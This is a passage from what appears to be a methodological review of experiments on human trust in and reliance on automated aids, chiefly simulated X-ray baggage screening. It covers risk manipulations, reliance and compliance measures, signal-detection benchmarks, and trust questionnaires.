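Clearing every bag loses points, even though it is right 70% of the time. Following the poorer detector, which is right only 65% of the time, gains points but is barely better than searching every bag. After the detector shows "SAFE", the chance of a weapon is still about 19%, just below the threshold for searching.

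### Was leaving the detector off a mistake?

Students who had a choice left the detector off for most bags. Whether that was disuse depends on how much the detector could add to what they could see themselves. A student who was right on 80% of bags of either kind, and whose errors were unrelated to the detector's, would earn 28.5 points per bag working alone.

The poorer detector cannot help this student, even if its advice is instant, because the best decision is always the one the student would have made without it. If the student sees no weapon and the detector gives an alert, the chance of a weapon is about 17%, so the student should still clear the bag. If the student sees a weapon and the detector shows "SAFE", the chance is 48%, so the student should still search. Only students who were right less than about 76% of the time had reason to search when they saw no weapon but the poorer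 detector gave an alert.

If the better detector gives an alert when the student sees nothing, the chance of a weapon is 38%, so the bag is worth searching. A student who searches whenever either of them finds something earns 34.5 points per bag, six more than a student working alone.

Waiting five seconds for the detector left students less time for other bags. It did not change the time penalty of 10 points a minute, because every session lasted 20 minutes and everyone lost the same 200 points. Students averaged 3,357 points before the penalty, or about 14 points every five seconds. At that rate, using the better detector raises a student's score only if it adds less than about two seconds to the time spent on a bag.

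That is possible, because students could examine the picture while the detector ran. Someone who needed five seconds to look anyway would have lost almost no time. The calculation also depends on students never running out of bags. Perfect decisions on 120 bags would earn 5,700 if exactly 30% contained weapons, but the top score was 6,325, so the fastest students may have seen some images twice.

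Leaving the poorer detector off therefore made sense for anyone reasonably good at the task. Leaving the better one off also made sense for bags that took a second or two to judge, but was probably a mistake for difficult bags.

Drzakowski paid $50 to the student with the most points in each condition and nothing to the others. Students' comments suggested that the prize motivated them. Separate prizes were fair because students with the better detector would otherwise have had an advantage. But if each of the eight conditions had about 32 students, the average student could expect to win only about $1.60.

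A prize for the top score can also reward gambling. Students who think they are behind gain nothing by finishing fifth, so they may take risks such as racing through the bags. Following the 20% rule gives the highest average score, but it is not always the best way to beat 31 other people. Paying a small amount for every point would have matched the incentive to the rule more closely.

### Threatening to extend the session

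Chancey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested whether people act on their trust only when something is at stake. Eighty-eight people flew a simulated aircraft while using a warning system that was 90% reliable at some times and 60% at others. Its errors were mostly false alarms for half the participants and mostly misses for the rest. The researchers told the high-risk group, but not the low-risk group, that poor performance would lengthen the session without extra pay.

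When the system gave more false alarms, people complied with its alarms less. When it missed more problems, they relied on it less, in the narrow sense that they were less willing to assume all was well when it was silent. To find out whether trust explained these changes, the researchers used mediation analysis, which tests whether the false-alarm rate is related to trust and whether trust is in turn related to behaviour. In the high-risk group, trust in the system's purpose (why it was built) linked false alarms to compliance, and trust in its process (how it works) linked false alarms to reliance. The researchers found neither link in the low-risk group.

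*The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), the dissertation that reports the same experiment, explains the result by saying that trust affects behaviour only if people face a clear choice about depending on the system and recognise a risk. That makes sense, since someone with nothing to lose may ignore an alarm simply because they are busy. But each risk group had only 44 people, half of whom used the version prone to false alarms. The experimenters also did not assign trust at random, so something else could have lowered both trust and compliance.

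Sato and colleagues (2020) used a similar threat, leading half of their 40 participants to believe that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. Participants performed the cockpit tasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, trying to keep a drifting marker on target while a warning system monitored a set of gauges. In each 20-minute block, the system gave 14 correct alarms and six false ones and missed nothing, so its positive predictive value was 70%.

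The threat raised perceived risk, as intended. On a questionnaire with a maximum score of 60, the threatened group rated the risk at 44 and the other group at 30. A difference this large was about 150 times more likely if the threat had an effect than if it had none.

The threat's effect on trust was much less clear. When the marker needed more correction, the threatened group rated the system's performance slightly higher (48.5 against 45.2 on the easier version), while the other group rated it slightly lower (42.8 against 46.3). There was moderate evidence that the groups responded differently, but no convincing evidence of a change within either group. Participants reported about the same workload on both versions, so it is unclear why the harder one would have changed their trust. The threat had no clear effect on where they looked, how quickly they responded or how many errors they made.

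### Choosing a route for a convoy

Cover stories let researchers describe consequences much worse than participants really face. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2012) had 40 people choose routes for a military convoy with advice from a person and an automated tool, and varied the danger of attack in the story. Participants relied more on the tool when the danger was high.

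Participants may have turned to the tool in the high-risk version because the human adviser's advice looked bad. The adviser always recommended a route that conflicted with the record of past attacks, and gave no reasons. This is a simpler explanation than a preference for machines when lives are at stake. In a route-planning experiment by Perkins and colleagues (2010), where the story described driving hazards, people relied on the automation less when the risk was high.

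For *In Automation We Trust*, Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016) had 126 undergraduates do the convoy task online. Each student chose one of three routes through a hostile city. One route looked safest on a map of where bombs had exploded and where insurgents were active. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a second route, and nobody recommended the third. The researchers randomly varied only whether students saw the map first, the officer first or both together.

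All the students had the same story, so the experiment did not manipulate risk. Afterwards, the researchers asked them a single question about how risky the situation had seemed. Students who saw more risk trusted the officer more, with trust rising 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived risk. Perceived risk was unrelated to trust in the map, but students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less.

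These results do not show that danger makes people turn to other people. Students who trusted the officer may have taken what he told them about the city more seriously and therefore seen more risk. It is also unclear how dangerous the task seemed. Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, report the same experiment and print the same averages under different labels. The regression results fit an average risk rating of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.79, a combination that is impossible on the five-point scale both papers describe.

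Students' choices did not follow their trust ratings. Slightly more students took the officer's route than the map's, but the difference was not significant, and perceived risk did not predict whose advice they took. Pearson and colleagues concede that the map was not true automation, because it displayed information and students had to work out which route that information supported. Each student made only one decision, so the experiment could not show whether anyone became more cautious as the danger grew.

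### A fall in virtual reality

Hoesterey and Onnasch (2021) wanted participants to feel that they were in danger themselves. In *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research*, they tested a virtual world in which people work at different heights and may fall if they make a mistake. The height had medium to large effects, and the researchers later used the method to study automation.

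In their next experiment, 65 people repaired transmitter masts on another planet. For each repair, the participant used several instruments to work out the state of the atmosphere, coated a ramp with a protective alloy to match, and walked out along the ramp. If the coating was wrong, the ramp began to crack, and anyone who did not get back in time fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white. Everyone alternated between blocks of repairs at half a metre above the ground and blocks at 70 metres.

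One group had an aid that narrowed down the possible diagnoses but left participants to complete the diagnosis using the instruments. The other group's aid gave the complete diagnosis and the alloy to use, so participants could skip the instruments. The researchers told both groups to check the advice. Neither aid made a mistake, but participants did not know that.

People rated the work at 70 metres as clearly riskier than at half a metre, although the difference shrank as they got used to it. Their trust ratings did not differ between the two heights, but those with the complete diagnosis checked more instruments at 70 metres. They still checked less than the other group at both heights, by 0.94 standard deviations at half a metre and 0.69 at 70 metres.

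Of the experiments that varied risk, this one gives the best evidence that stakes change how people use automation, because each person worked at both heights and the aid was equally good at both. But the aid never failed, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra checking would have caught errors. The researchers also excluded three people who never checked anything, because their behaviour was unusual. These people had ignored the instructions, but they were also the clearest examples of the behaviour under study.

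Even in a vivid setting, too few participants may use the automation for the experiment to work as planned. In *Red or blue door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual maze in a simulated military operation while a drone advised them where to go. So few followed its advice that the researchers could not carry out their planned analysis of how trust changes after the drone fails. Drzakowski had run into the same problem with the optional weapon detector.

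### Can points stand in for a missed bomb?

Experimenters cannot make a student feel what a screener would feel after letting a bomb onto an aircraft. Losing 100 points, staying late and experiencing a simulated fall in a laboratory are trivial by comparison. If people behave differently when lives depend on them, experiments with small losses might be a poor guide to behavior at real checkpoints.

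One way to create stakes without real danger is to change the relative size of the losses, because the best decision depends on it. Multiplying every score in the X-ray task by 1,000 leaves the threshold for searching at a 20% chance of a weapon. Raising only the penalty for a missed weapon, from 100 points to 1,000, lowers the threshold to about 4%. The chance of a weapon is about 7% even after the better detector shows "SAFE", so with the higher penalty a student with no other information should search the bag anyway. An experimenter can give the 100-point and 1,000-point penalties to different groups and see whether people change their criterion and stop accepting "SAFE" verdicts.

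The reply is weaker when applied to effort. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change which bags to search, but it makes a second look more worthwhile. Someone playing for $1.60 may reasonably accept a few extra misses to avoid checking, whereas a screener should not. The virtual-reality experiment supports this part of the objection, because people checked more at 70 metres with the same aid and task. Low-stakes experiments may therefore exaggerate how little people check automation at work. They are more useful for comparing two aids or two scoring systems than for estimating how often real operators will miss an error.

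Participants may also care about things that the scoring leaves out. Drzakowski suspected this of students who searched more bags than the points justified. Douer and Meyer's formula uses the values a person places on each outcome, which may differ from the points on the screen. A student who searches a bag with a 10% chance of containing a weapon may have misjudged the odds, or may hate the thought of missing a weapon. If the student's threshold for searching moves when the experimenter changes the penalty, the points are having some effect, even if the threshold never reaches the ideal.

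Real screeners hardly ever face a bomb either. Day to day, they are more likely to worry about a growing queue or failing a test with a simulated explosive, and points and time penalties resemble those worries fairly well.

### Limits on danger and deception

Even simulated danger can distress people, so Hoesterey and Onnasch warned participants about the heights and the possible fall in the invitation to their experiment and again when they arrived. They screened people for a severe fear of heights and excluded one. Participants could stop at any time by taking off the headset, and one quit after first seeing the drop. The researchers also chose not to induce extreme fear and kept the sessions fairly short.

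Because these precautions kept the people who would have found the heights most frightening out of the data, the experiment may underestimate how strongly danger affects behaviour. Short sessions also make it hard to study what happens once people are thoroughly used to a risk, as many pilots and plant operators are. Hoesterey and Onnasch suggest bringing the same participants back for several sessions.

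Deception is another concern. Drzakowski's false practice scores probably did little harm, since students soon saw their true results and were debriefed at the end. Sato and colleagues threatened to make people repeat the experiment, but never did so and explained the threat afterwards. Even so, a threat to keep volunteers longer is hard to reconcile with their right to leave, and students who learn that such threats are empty may not believe the next one.

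Experimenters can often get a similar effect without deceiving participants. Drzakowski could have given some students easy practice bags and others hard ones, then reported their true scores, although the two groups would have had different practice. An experimenter can also give everyone a real bonus at the start and deduct from it for mistakes or delay, instead of making an empty threat. The Battelle researchers did this by starting drivers with $15 and reducing it while they sat in simulated traffic.

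## How trust and reliance are measured

In Hoesterey and Onnasch's virtual world, people checked more instruments at 70 metres than at half a metre, but rated their trust in the aid the same at both heights. With questionnaires alone, the researchers would have concluded that height made no difference. An experiment's findings can therefore depend on whether researchers record what people do or ask them what they think.

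### Use, disagreement and caught errors

Drzakowski calculated three rates from what students did in the X-ray task:

use rate = bags on which the student turned on the detector before deciding / all bags screened

disagreement rate = bags on which the student went against the detector's verdict / all bags screened

correct disagreement rate = wrong verdicts the student overruled / wrong verdicts the student received

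Suppose a student gets a verdict on each of 100 bags, and 15 of the verdicts are wrong. The student overrules nine of the wrong verdicts and six of the right ones. The disagreement rate is 15/100, or 15%, and the correct disagreement rate, as defined in the thesis's methods chapter, is 9/15, or 60%. The results chapter prints a looser formula for the correct disagreement rate, dividing all disagreements by the number of wrong verdicts, which would give this student 100%. The methods chapter's definition is better because overruling a correct verdict is not good monitoring.

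The plain disagreement rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how often the aid is wrong. Among students who had to use the detector, those who disagreed with it more scored fewer points (a correlation of −0.48). That doesn't mean disagreeing was a mistake, because students with the better detector scored more and also had fewer errors to overrule. The correct disagreement rate, which accounts for the number of errors, had almost no correlation with points (−0.07).

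The disagreement rate is also misleading when the aid is optional. A student who consults the detector on 10 of 100 bags and rejects five of its verdicts has a disagreement rate of only 5%. Dividing by the number of verdicts the student received would give 50%, which describes much better how the student treated the advice.

Even the correct disagreement rate measures the result of checking rather than the checking itself. A student can look carefully at every object in a bag and still miss a knife behind a laptop. Hoesterey and Onnasch avoided this problem by counting the instruments people consulted, and researchers using cockpit tasks can track where people look. In the X-ray task the picture is always on the screen, so without an eye tracker the experimenter cannot tell whether a student who missed the knife searched carefully or didn't search at all.

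### Why agreement is not reliance

Many experiments record only whether a person's final answer matches the aid's. But if the person and the aid are both usually right, their answers will often match even when the person hasn't seen the aid's answer.

The table shows two invented students who each screen 100 bags with an aid that is right on 80 of them. One student is right on 80 bags and ignores the aid. The other student's initial answers are right on only 60 bags, but this student sometimes switches to the aid's answer. The students' own errors are unrelated to the aid's.

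| Per 100 bags | Ignores the aid | Sometimes switches |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matches the aid's | 68 | 56 |
| First answer differs from the aid's | 32 | 44 |
| Switches when the aid is right | 0 | 9 |
| Switches when the aid is wrong | 0 | 3 |
| Final answer matches the aid's | 68 | 68 |
| Final answer is right | 80 | 66 |

Both students' final answers match the aid's on 68 bags, although one student never used its advice. An experimenter who recorded only final answers could not tell the students apart by their agreement with the aid. Also recording the first answers lets the experimenter calculate the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the aid's answer. It is 0% for the student who never used the advice and 12/44, or 27%, for the other.

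The switch fraction doesn't show whether switching was wise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure this and finds that they used different definitions. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, in which a person over-relies by ending up with the aid's wrong answer and under-relies by rejecting its right one. By that definition, the student who ignored the aid over-relied on it four times, because both of them happened to be wrong on four bags.

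Another ten experiments used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which leave out the cases where the person and the aid agreed from the start:

relative AI reliance = switches to the aid's right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right

relative self-reliance = refusals to switch to the aid's wrong answer / cases where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong

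The student who sometimes switches scores 9/32, or 28%, on relative AI reliance and 9/12, or 75%, on relative self-reliance. The student who ignores the aid scores 0% and 100%. These figures describe the two students much better than their identical agreement does. (The appendix of the review misprints the formula for relative self-reliance, with the same quantity above and below the line.)

For numerical judgements, researchers can measure the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and the first estimate. If someone first estimates 40, the aid suggests 60 and the final estimate is 50, the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. The review prints this formula upside down, which would give 2.

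Relative self-reliance is hard to measure precisely when an aid is good, because the aid makes few errors. Someone who screens 100 bags with a 93% accurate aid sees about seven wrong verdicts, and may have initially judged only five or six of those bags correctly. A single decision then changes the score by almost 20 percentage points.

### What a first answer changes

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice also changes the task. They have to search the whole bag first, so the aid cannot save them any effort, and they may feel committed to their first answer. Holland and colleagues suspected that this commitment had affected their colour experiments. Researchers also use the procedure to reduce over-reliance. It is one form of "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept advice, which Raees and Papangelis list among the methods that have improved reliance.

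In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice, and a few experiments also tested people who saw the advice straight away. Asking for a first answer is a reasonable way to study how people weigh advice against their own opinion, but a poor way to find out whether baggage screeners with an automated aid stop looking at the bags, because it forces them to look.

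An experimenter can instead have participants screen one set of bags alone and a similar set with the aid. The unaided set shows how often each person would agree with the aid by chance, without making them commit to an answer before seeing the advice on each bag. However, this design cannot show which answers the advice changed. Practice or fatigue may also affect whichever set comes later, so the experimenter should vary the order.

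### Responses to alarms and to silence

An overall rate of agreement also mixes compliance with the aid's alarms and reliance, in the narrow sense, on its silence or its "SAFE" verdicts. In the X-ray task, a researcher could measure the two like this:

compliance rate = bags searched after an alert / all alerts

narrow reliance rate = bags cleared after "SAFE" / all "SAFE" verdicts

A person can have a high rate of compliance and a low rate of reliance, or the reverse. For example, someone who searches every bag complies with every alert but relies on none of the "SAFE" verdicts. Measuring the two rates separately lets an experimenter distinguish the effects of false alarms from those of misses.

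Both rates also need a baseline. If 30% of bags contain weapons, a student who correctly judges 80% of bags with weapons and 80% of those without, while ignoring Drzakowski's better detector, would still search about 63% of the bags that set off an alert and clear about 76% of those marked "SAFE". Only the difference from these figures is evidence that the detector influenced anyone. The same caution applies to CASRA's report that several studies found compliance rises with an aid's positive predictive value.

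Researchers can also calculate a person's criterion separately for bags with and without an alarm. If the aid has any influence, people should need less evidence to say "target" after an alarm than after silence. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, found this shift in all three experiments, with the criterion c differing by about 1.3 between the aid's two verdicts. They warn, though, that a shift doesn't show how people use the advice, because any strategy that leads people to agree with the aid will produce one, including following it on some occasions and ignoring it on others.

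### How well a person and an aid could do together

If a person's d′ rises from 2.0 to 2.5 with an aid, that is an improvement, but how good a result it is depends on how much the aid could have helped. Researchers therefore calculate the highest d′ the person could have achieved by combining their own judgement with the aid's.

To do this, they treat what the person sees and what the aid detects as two numbers, each of which tends to be higher when a target is present. Both numbers vary with a standard deviation of 1, so the gap between their averages for targets and non-targets is d′. The decision maker multiplies each number by a weight, w, and adds the results. If the errors of the person and the aid are unrelated, the sensitivity of the team is:

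d′team = (w₁ × d′person + w₂ × d′aid) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

The top line is the gap between the averages of the combined evidence, and the bottom line is its standard deviation. The result is highest when each weight is proportional to the sensitivity of that party, and the formula then becomes:

d′ideal = √(d′person² + d′aid²)

If a person has a d′ of 2 and an aid has a d′ of 3, the ideal d′ for the team is √13, or 3.61. The team can reach it only if the aid reports how strong its evidence is, because a simple yes or no leaves out some of that information. The best way to use a yes-or-no aid is to shift one's criterion by the right amount after each answer. If the aid is right 93% of the time and targets are as common as non-targets, a person should overrule a "no" only when what they see is at least 13 times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target.

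Bartlett and McCarley compared participants with this ideal and with several less efficient rules. The table applies the rules to the person and aid in the example, assuming neither favours one answer.

| How the person uses the aid | d′ of the team |
|---|---|
| Weighs both by their sensitivity | 3.61 |
| Weighs both equally | 3.54 |
| Moves the criterion by the best amount after each yes or no | 3.27 |
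| Says "target" if either of them would | 3.09 |
| Always follows the more sensitive of the two | 3.00 |
| Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | 2.91 |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 2.42 |
| Ignores the aid | 2.00 |

Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. They knew an automated aid was right 93% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of 3. In the 40-person experiment where the aid also gave the strength of its evidence, participants' d′ rose by 0.48. Ideal weighting would have raised it by about 1.54, so they got less than a third of the possible benefit.

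A second group of 37 people saw only the aid's choice of colour and improved by 0.55, so showing the strength of the evidence as well seems to have made no difference. Another 36 people saw the strength of the evidence, gained points for correct answers and lost them for wrong ones, and improved by 0.58. In all three experiments, people's sensitivity was closest to what they would have achieved by following the aid in 93% of disagreements. On average, they would have done better by following the more sensitive of the two, themselves or the aid, which was usually the aid.

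Participants' criteria shifted much less with the aid's verdict than they would have if participants had followed it in 93% of disagreements. Different strategies can produce the same d′, so a good match to one rule shows how much people benefited from the aid but not how they made their decisions.

### Aided baggage screening compared with the ideal

Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022) made the same comparison for baggage screening in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*. Participants searched coloured X-ray images of bags for a knife, both alone and with a 93% reliable aid that displayed its verdict as text. Across three experiments, the researchers varied when the verdict appeared, how certain participants were about what the target would look like, and how common targets were.

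Aided performance was similar in all three experiments and closest to the coin-toss rule, the least efficient one the researchers considered. The aid helped people even less than it had with coloured dots. In the example above, tossing a coin gives a d′ of 2.42, whereas always following the aid's advice would give 3.00.

This is strong evidence of disuse because, unlike simple agreement, it accounts for what each person could do alone. It also fits the low use of advice in earlier versions of the X-ray task. The difference between dots and bags may be because a knife looks obvious once someone has found it. A person who has searched a bag and found nothing may therefore feel sure that it is safe, whereas few people feel sure that an image is 52% orange. The experiments did not test this explanation. The average may also combine people who mostly obeyed the aid with people who mostly ignored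 it.

Across the three experiments, the timing of the advice made little difference to how efficiently people used it. This makes it easier to compare versions of the X-ray task that show the advice at different times.

*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that pairs of people came much closer to the ideal than people working with an aid did, even though the aid was fairly sensitive and reported how certain it was. This means people are not simply bad at combining opinions. Pairs may do better partly because they can discuss a case and explain their doubts.

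Efficiency is not a measure of good judgement, however. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's performance, yet people came closest to the ideal with the 60% aid. Under the formula, an aid that is right 60% of the time has a d′ of about 0.5 and can raise a person's d′ only from 2.00 to 2.06, so ignoring it barely lowers performance. An aid that is right 96% of the time could raise it to about 4. People who give every aid too little weight will therefore score as more efficient with a poor aid than with a good one.

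Comparing the team with the aid alone can also mislead. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou reports that people with the yes/no alarm beat the aid's own d′ by about 70% when the aid was 70% accurate, 41% when it was 80% accurate and 11% when it was 90% accurate. Zhou takes this to mean that the person adds less as the aid improves. But the advantage would shrink, from about 115% to 27%, even if a person with a d′ of 2 combined their judgement with the same aids perfectly. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that people used the better aids badly.

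The ideal also assumes that the person's errors and the aid's are unrelated. Experimenters can easily arrange this by scripting the aid to err on random images. But if the aid tends to miss the same hard-to-see knives as the person, combining their judgments improves accuracy less, and the formula underestimates people's efficiency.

### Asking people about trust

None of these measures shows why someone followed or ignored an aid. A screener may accept an alert because the detector seems competent or because checking is tedious. Researchers use questionnaires to separate attitudes from other reasons.

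Before the main session, Drzakowski's students rated six statements about the Automatic Weapons Detector (AWD), including "I can depend on the AWD." The other five were about whether it was trustworthy, competent, predictable and responsible, and whether the student had faith in it. Students who gave one statement a high rating tended to rate the others highly too, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88. Alpha measures how consistently a set of questions ranks people. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

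The questionnaire about automation in general was much less consistent, with an alpha of about 0.60. One of its four parts had an alpha of only 0.08. That part had just two questions, one of them about programming a video recorder. A scale with inconsistent questions measures differences between people less accurately, so a weak correlation with it may understate the real relationship.

A high alpha doesn't guarantee that a questionnaire measures what its name suggests. Muir and Moray found that ratings of the pump's competence accounted for 81% of the variance in trust. But Drzakowski points out that their questions about competence and responsibility were worded almost identically. People could hardly answer them differently, so the result can't show that competence matters more than responsibility.

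In *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, Merritt and Ilgen (2008) examined what trust questions measure. They had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and answer the same six trust questions before and after using an automated aid. The answers before use reflected dispositional trust, a general readiness to trust machines. The answers after use reflected history-based trust, which comes from experience with the particular machine. The two kinds of trust were related to different variables.

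This makes sense, because someone who has never used a detector has little to go on except the instructions and their opinion of machines. The thesis shows the same change. Trust before and after the session correlated at 0.52 among students who could leave the detector off and at 0.35 among those who saw it judge every bag. More experience may have moved trust further from its starting point, although a difference this size could also be due to chance. An experimenter who averages the two ratings, or measures trust once without saying when, risks confusing a person's character with their opinion of the aid.

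Merritt and Ilgen also found that students' perceptions of the machine explained 52% of the variance in trust beyond what its actual characteristics explained. Two people can see the same detector make the same errors and disagree about how competent it is. That is a good reason to ask people what they noticed instead of assuming they noticed what the experimenter programmed.

The 52% may overstate the role of perception. If the six questions were the ones in the thesis, they asked whether the machine was competent and predictable, which is close to asking what students perceived. People also tend to answer similar questions in similar ways, especially in one sitting. The design and the number of students are so close to those of the thesis that the two studies should probably not count as independent evidence.

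Hoff and Bashir (2015) drew a similar distinction in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, a review of 127 studies. They separate dispositional trust from learned trust and add situational trust, which depends on the circumstances. A screener might trust a detector more on a quiet morning than in front of a long queue, even though their opinion of machines in general and of this detector hasn't changed.

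### Trust from one trial to the next

Ratings taken only before and after a session can miss a temporary loss of trust, like the one Lee and Moray traced by asking for a rating after each trial. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of automated driving, describes people's trust as vague and unstable at first, then settling as they get to know the system. An error in the first minute could therefore have a larger effect than the same error half an hour later, so experimenters comparing two kinds of error should introduce them at the same point in the session.

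Frequent ratings also cause problems. Thirty-six questions are too many to ask after every bag, so researchers normally ask just one, and a single answer is more easily affected by a slip or a passing mood. The question also interrupts the work and prompts people to think about whether the aid deserves their trust. People may repeat the same number out of habit, or change it after each error because they think the experimenter expects them to. Asking every ten trials, as Holland and colleagues did, interrupts people less but may miss a brief drop in trust.

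Average trust ratings can also describe a pattern that few people follow. In *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people do a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector and grouped them by how their trust changed. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust fairly steadily as evidence accumulated. "Disbelievers" kept their trust low, and the trust of "oscillators" swung up and down. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector blindly, so the groups differed in behaviour as well as in ratings.

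The researchers also measured 28 personal characteristics and found that the groups differed on seven, including extraversion and neuroticism. With 28 comparisons, one or two are likely to look significant by chance, so some of the seven may not hold up. The types are also partly a product of the method, because a program set to sort people into three groups will do so even if people vary gradually. Another experiment would have to find the same types before anyone could use them to decide who needs what training.

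### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Trust often correlates with behaviour. In one of Muir and Moray's experiments, its correlation with time spent in automatic mode was 0.71. But Drzakowski recounts that when Lee and Moray varied the plant in 1992, operators used automatic control more as their trust fell. Many of them were running the pump by hand when the faults began, so they may have turned to the automation simply to try something else. A researcher who measured trust by the use of automation would have wrongly concluded that it rose.

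Measuring trust only at the end of a session can also make it look like a better predictor of behaviour than it is. In Drzakowski's X-ray task, students who reported more trust at the end of the session tended to have disagreed with the detector less often (a standardised coefficient of −0.54), but trust before the session did not significantly predict how often they disagreed.

Trust ratings and behaviour can disagree, so Raees and Papangelis recommend that researchers stop treating the ratings as a measure of reliance. They also want researchers to distinguish reliance in general from appropriate reliance, which means accepting the aid's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accuracy was the most common measure in the experiments they reviewed, but it cannot distinguish the two, because a person can be accurate by following a good aid without noticing its mistakes.

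In their review, Raees and Papangelis recommend a standard set of measures, so that results from different experiments are easier to compare. They also call for more attention to under-reliance, which only eight of the experiments reported, compared with 13 for over-reliance. This matters for baggage screening, where the best evidence suggests that people use good aids too little. They also recommend following people over repeated use and measuring their expertise and self-confidence. They note that most existing measures treat an answer as either right or wrong, which works for deciding whether a bag contains a knife but not for judging text drafted by an AI system.

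A standard set of measures would help, but it should not consist only of those that need a first answer. Experiments limited to those measures could not test whether people turn on an aid at all, which was Drzakowski's question, or whether they stop looking once they have it. For the X-ray task, a more useful minimum would be each person's unaided hit and false-alarm rates, their decisions after alarms and after "SAFE" verdicts, and how often they consulted an optional aid. Researchers could then calculate most of the other measures, including some that the original experimenters had not thought of.

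## Students and simulated bags compared with professionals and real checkpoints

Many of the participants in these experiments were students, and all of the bags were simulated. The findings might not hold at an airport, either because professional screeners behave differently from students or because the simulated task leaves out something that matters at a real checkpoint.

Professionals are better at the task than students, but that alone does little to undermine an experiment on students. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a red frame around a suspicious object improves detection. If the frame helps students and professional screeners equally, an experiment on students gives the right answer, even though students miss more knives. The result is misleading only if the frame helps one group much more than the other. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and to find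 one, a researcher has to test both groups with and without the frame.

### Students and screeners with the same aid

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports a test in which 30 certified screeners and 30 students looked for guns and knives in 265 X-ray images. A random half of each group had the aid with three settings and could change the setting at any time. The aid never missed a weapon, but on a quarter of the images it either raised a false alarm or marked a harmless object in a bag that had a weapon somewhere else.

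The hit and false-alarm rates in the table follow from each group's average d′ and criterion, so they are approximate.

| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid | Students, no aid | Students, aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Hit rate (calculated) | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| False-alarm rate (calculated) | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |
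| Weapons marked in the right place | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |

The aid raised students' d′ by 0.34 and screeners' by only 0.04. A researcher who tested only students would have recommended the aid, but an airport that followed the advice might have gained very little. The interaction for d′ narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but the interaction for marking weapons in the right place was significant (p = 0.009). With 15 people in each cell, this is moderate evidence that the aid helps students more than screeners, which should worry experimenters.

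The screeners had room to improve. The aid was right about whether a weapon was present on seven bags out of eight, if bags where it marked the wrong object count as correct. Screeners who used it were about as accurate, and students who used it were right on about three bags in four. The aid's "no target" message was never wrong, so anyone who knew this could have cleared those bags at once and spent the time on the others. But the researchers had told participants only that the aid might sometimes fail, and gave no feedback during the main test.

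Chavaillaz and colleagues expected students to follow the aid more than screeners did, but found the opposite. They suggest that screeners used the aid to confirm their own decisions, whereas students based their decisions on it. A simpler explanation is that screeners find more weapons, so they would agree with correct alarms more often even if they ignored the aid. The next table compares the observed rates with those expected from people who ignored the aid, assuming that its errors were split evenly between false alarms and wrongly placed marks.

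| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Said "target" after an alarm | 76% | 58% |
| Expected if they ignored the aid (calculated) | 62% | 41% |
| Said "no target" after "no target" | 96% | 88% |
| Expected if they ignored the aid (calculated) | 94% | 89% |

Alarms shifted screeners' responses by about 14 percentage points and students' by about 17, so the whole difference in compliance between the groups could come from their differing skill at finding weapons. The observed figures for screeners also exclude three of the 15, who kept the aid switched off throughout, much as many of Drzakowski's students did.

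Average trust was 4.27 out of 7 for screeners and 3.95 for students, which is not a significant difference. Students who trusted the aid more complied with it more (a correlation of 0.56), while for screeners the correlation was close to zero. With 15 students and 12 screeners, the two correlations do not differ significantly, so they are not clear evidence of another interaction.

Some features of the design probably made the groups look more alike than they would at work. The researchers showed the images in grey because students don't know what the colours on an X-ray screen mean. This removed information that screeners normally use. The researchers also left out bombs, which students would not have recognised. But the screeners averaged about 46 years old and the students about 26, so not every difference between them is due to training.

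Students could narrow the gap with practice. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a study of 5,717 screeners over four years, in which detection improved quickly during roughly the first 50 hours of computer-based training and slowly after that. Students usually get about half an hour of practice, but a laboratory could give a small group 50 hours.

### Whether both groups search in the same way

Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues (2019), in *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, tested whether visual processing, short-term memory and mental speed predicted how well both groups did on an X-ray task and a conventional laboratory search task. The same abilities predicted performance in students and professionals, although the professionals did better with the X-rays. But the two tasks required largely different abilities. Using X-ray images in an experiment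 may therefore matter more than recruiting professional screeners.

In *Assessing visual search performance differences between Transportation Security Administration Officers and nonprofessional visual searchers*, Biggs, Cain and colleagues (2013) found that search time explained 59% of the variation in accuracy among people from a university, with slower searchers finding more. It explained 37% among the least experienced officers. For the most experienced officers, the best predictor of accuracy was how similar their search times were from one trial to the next.

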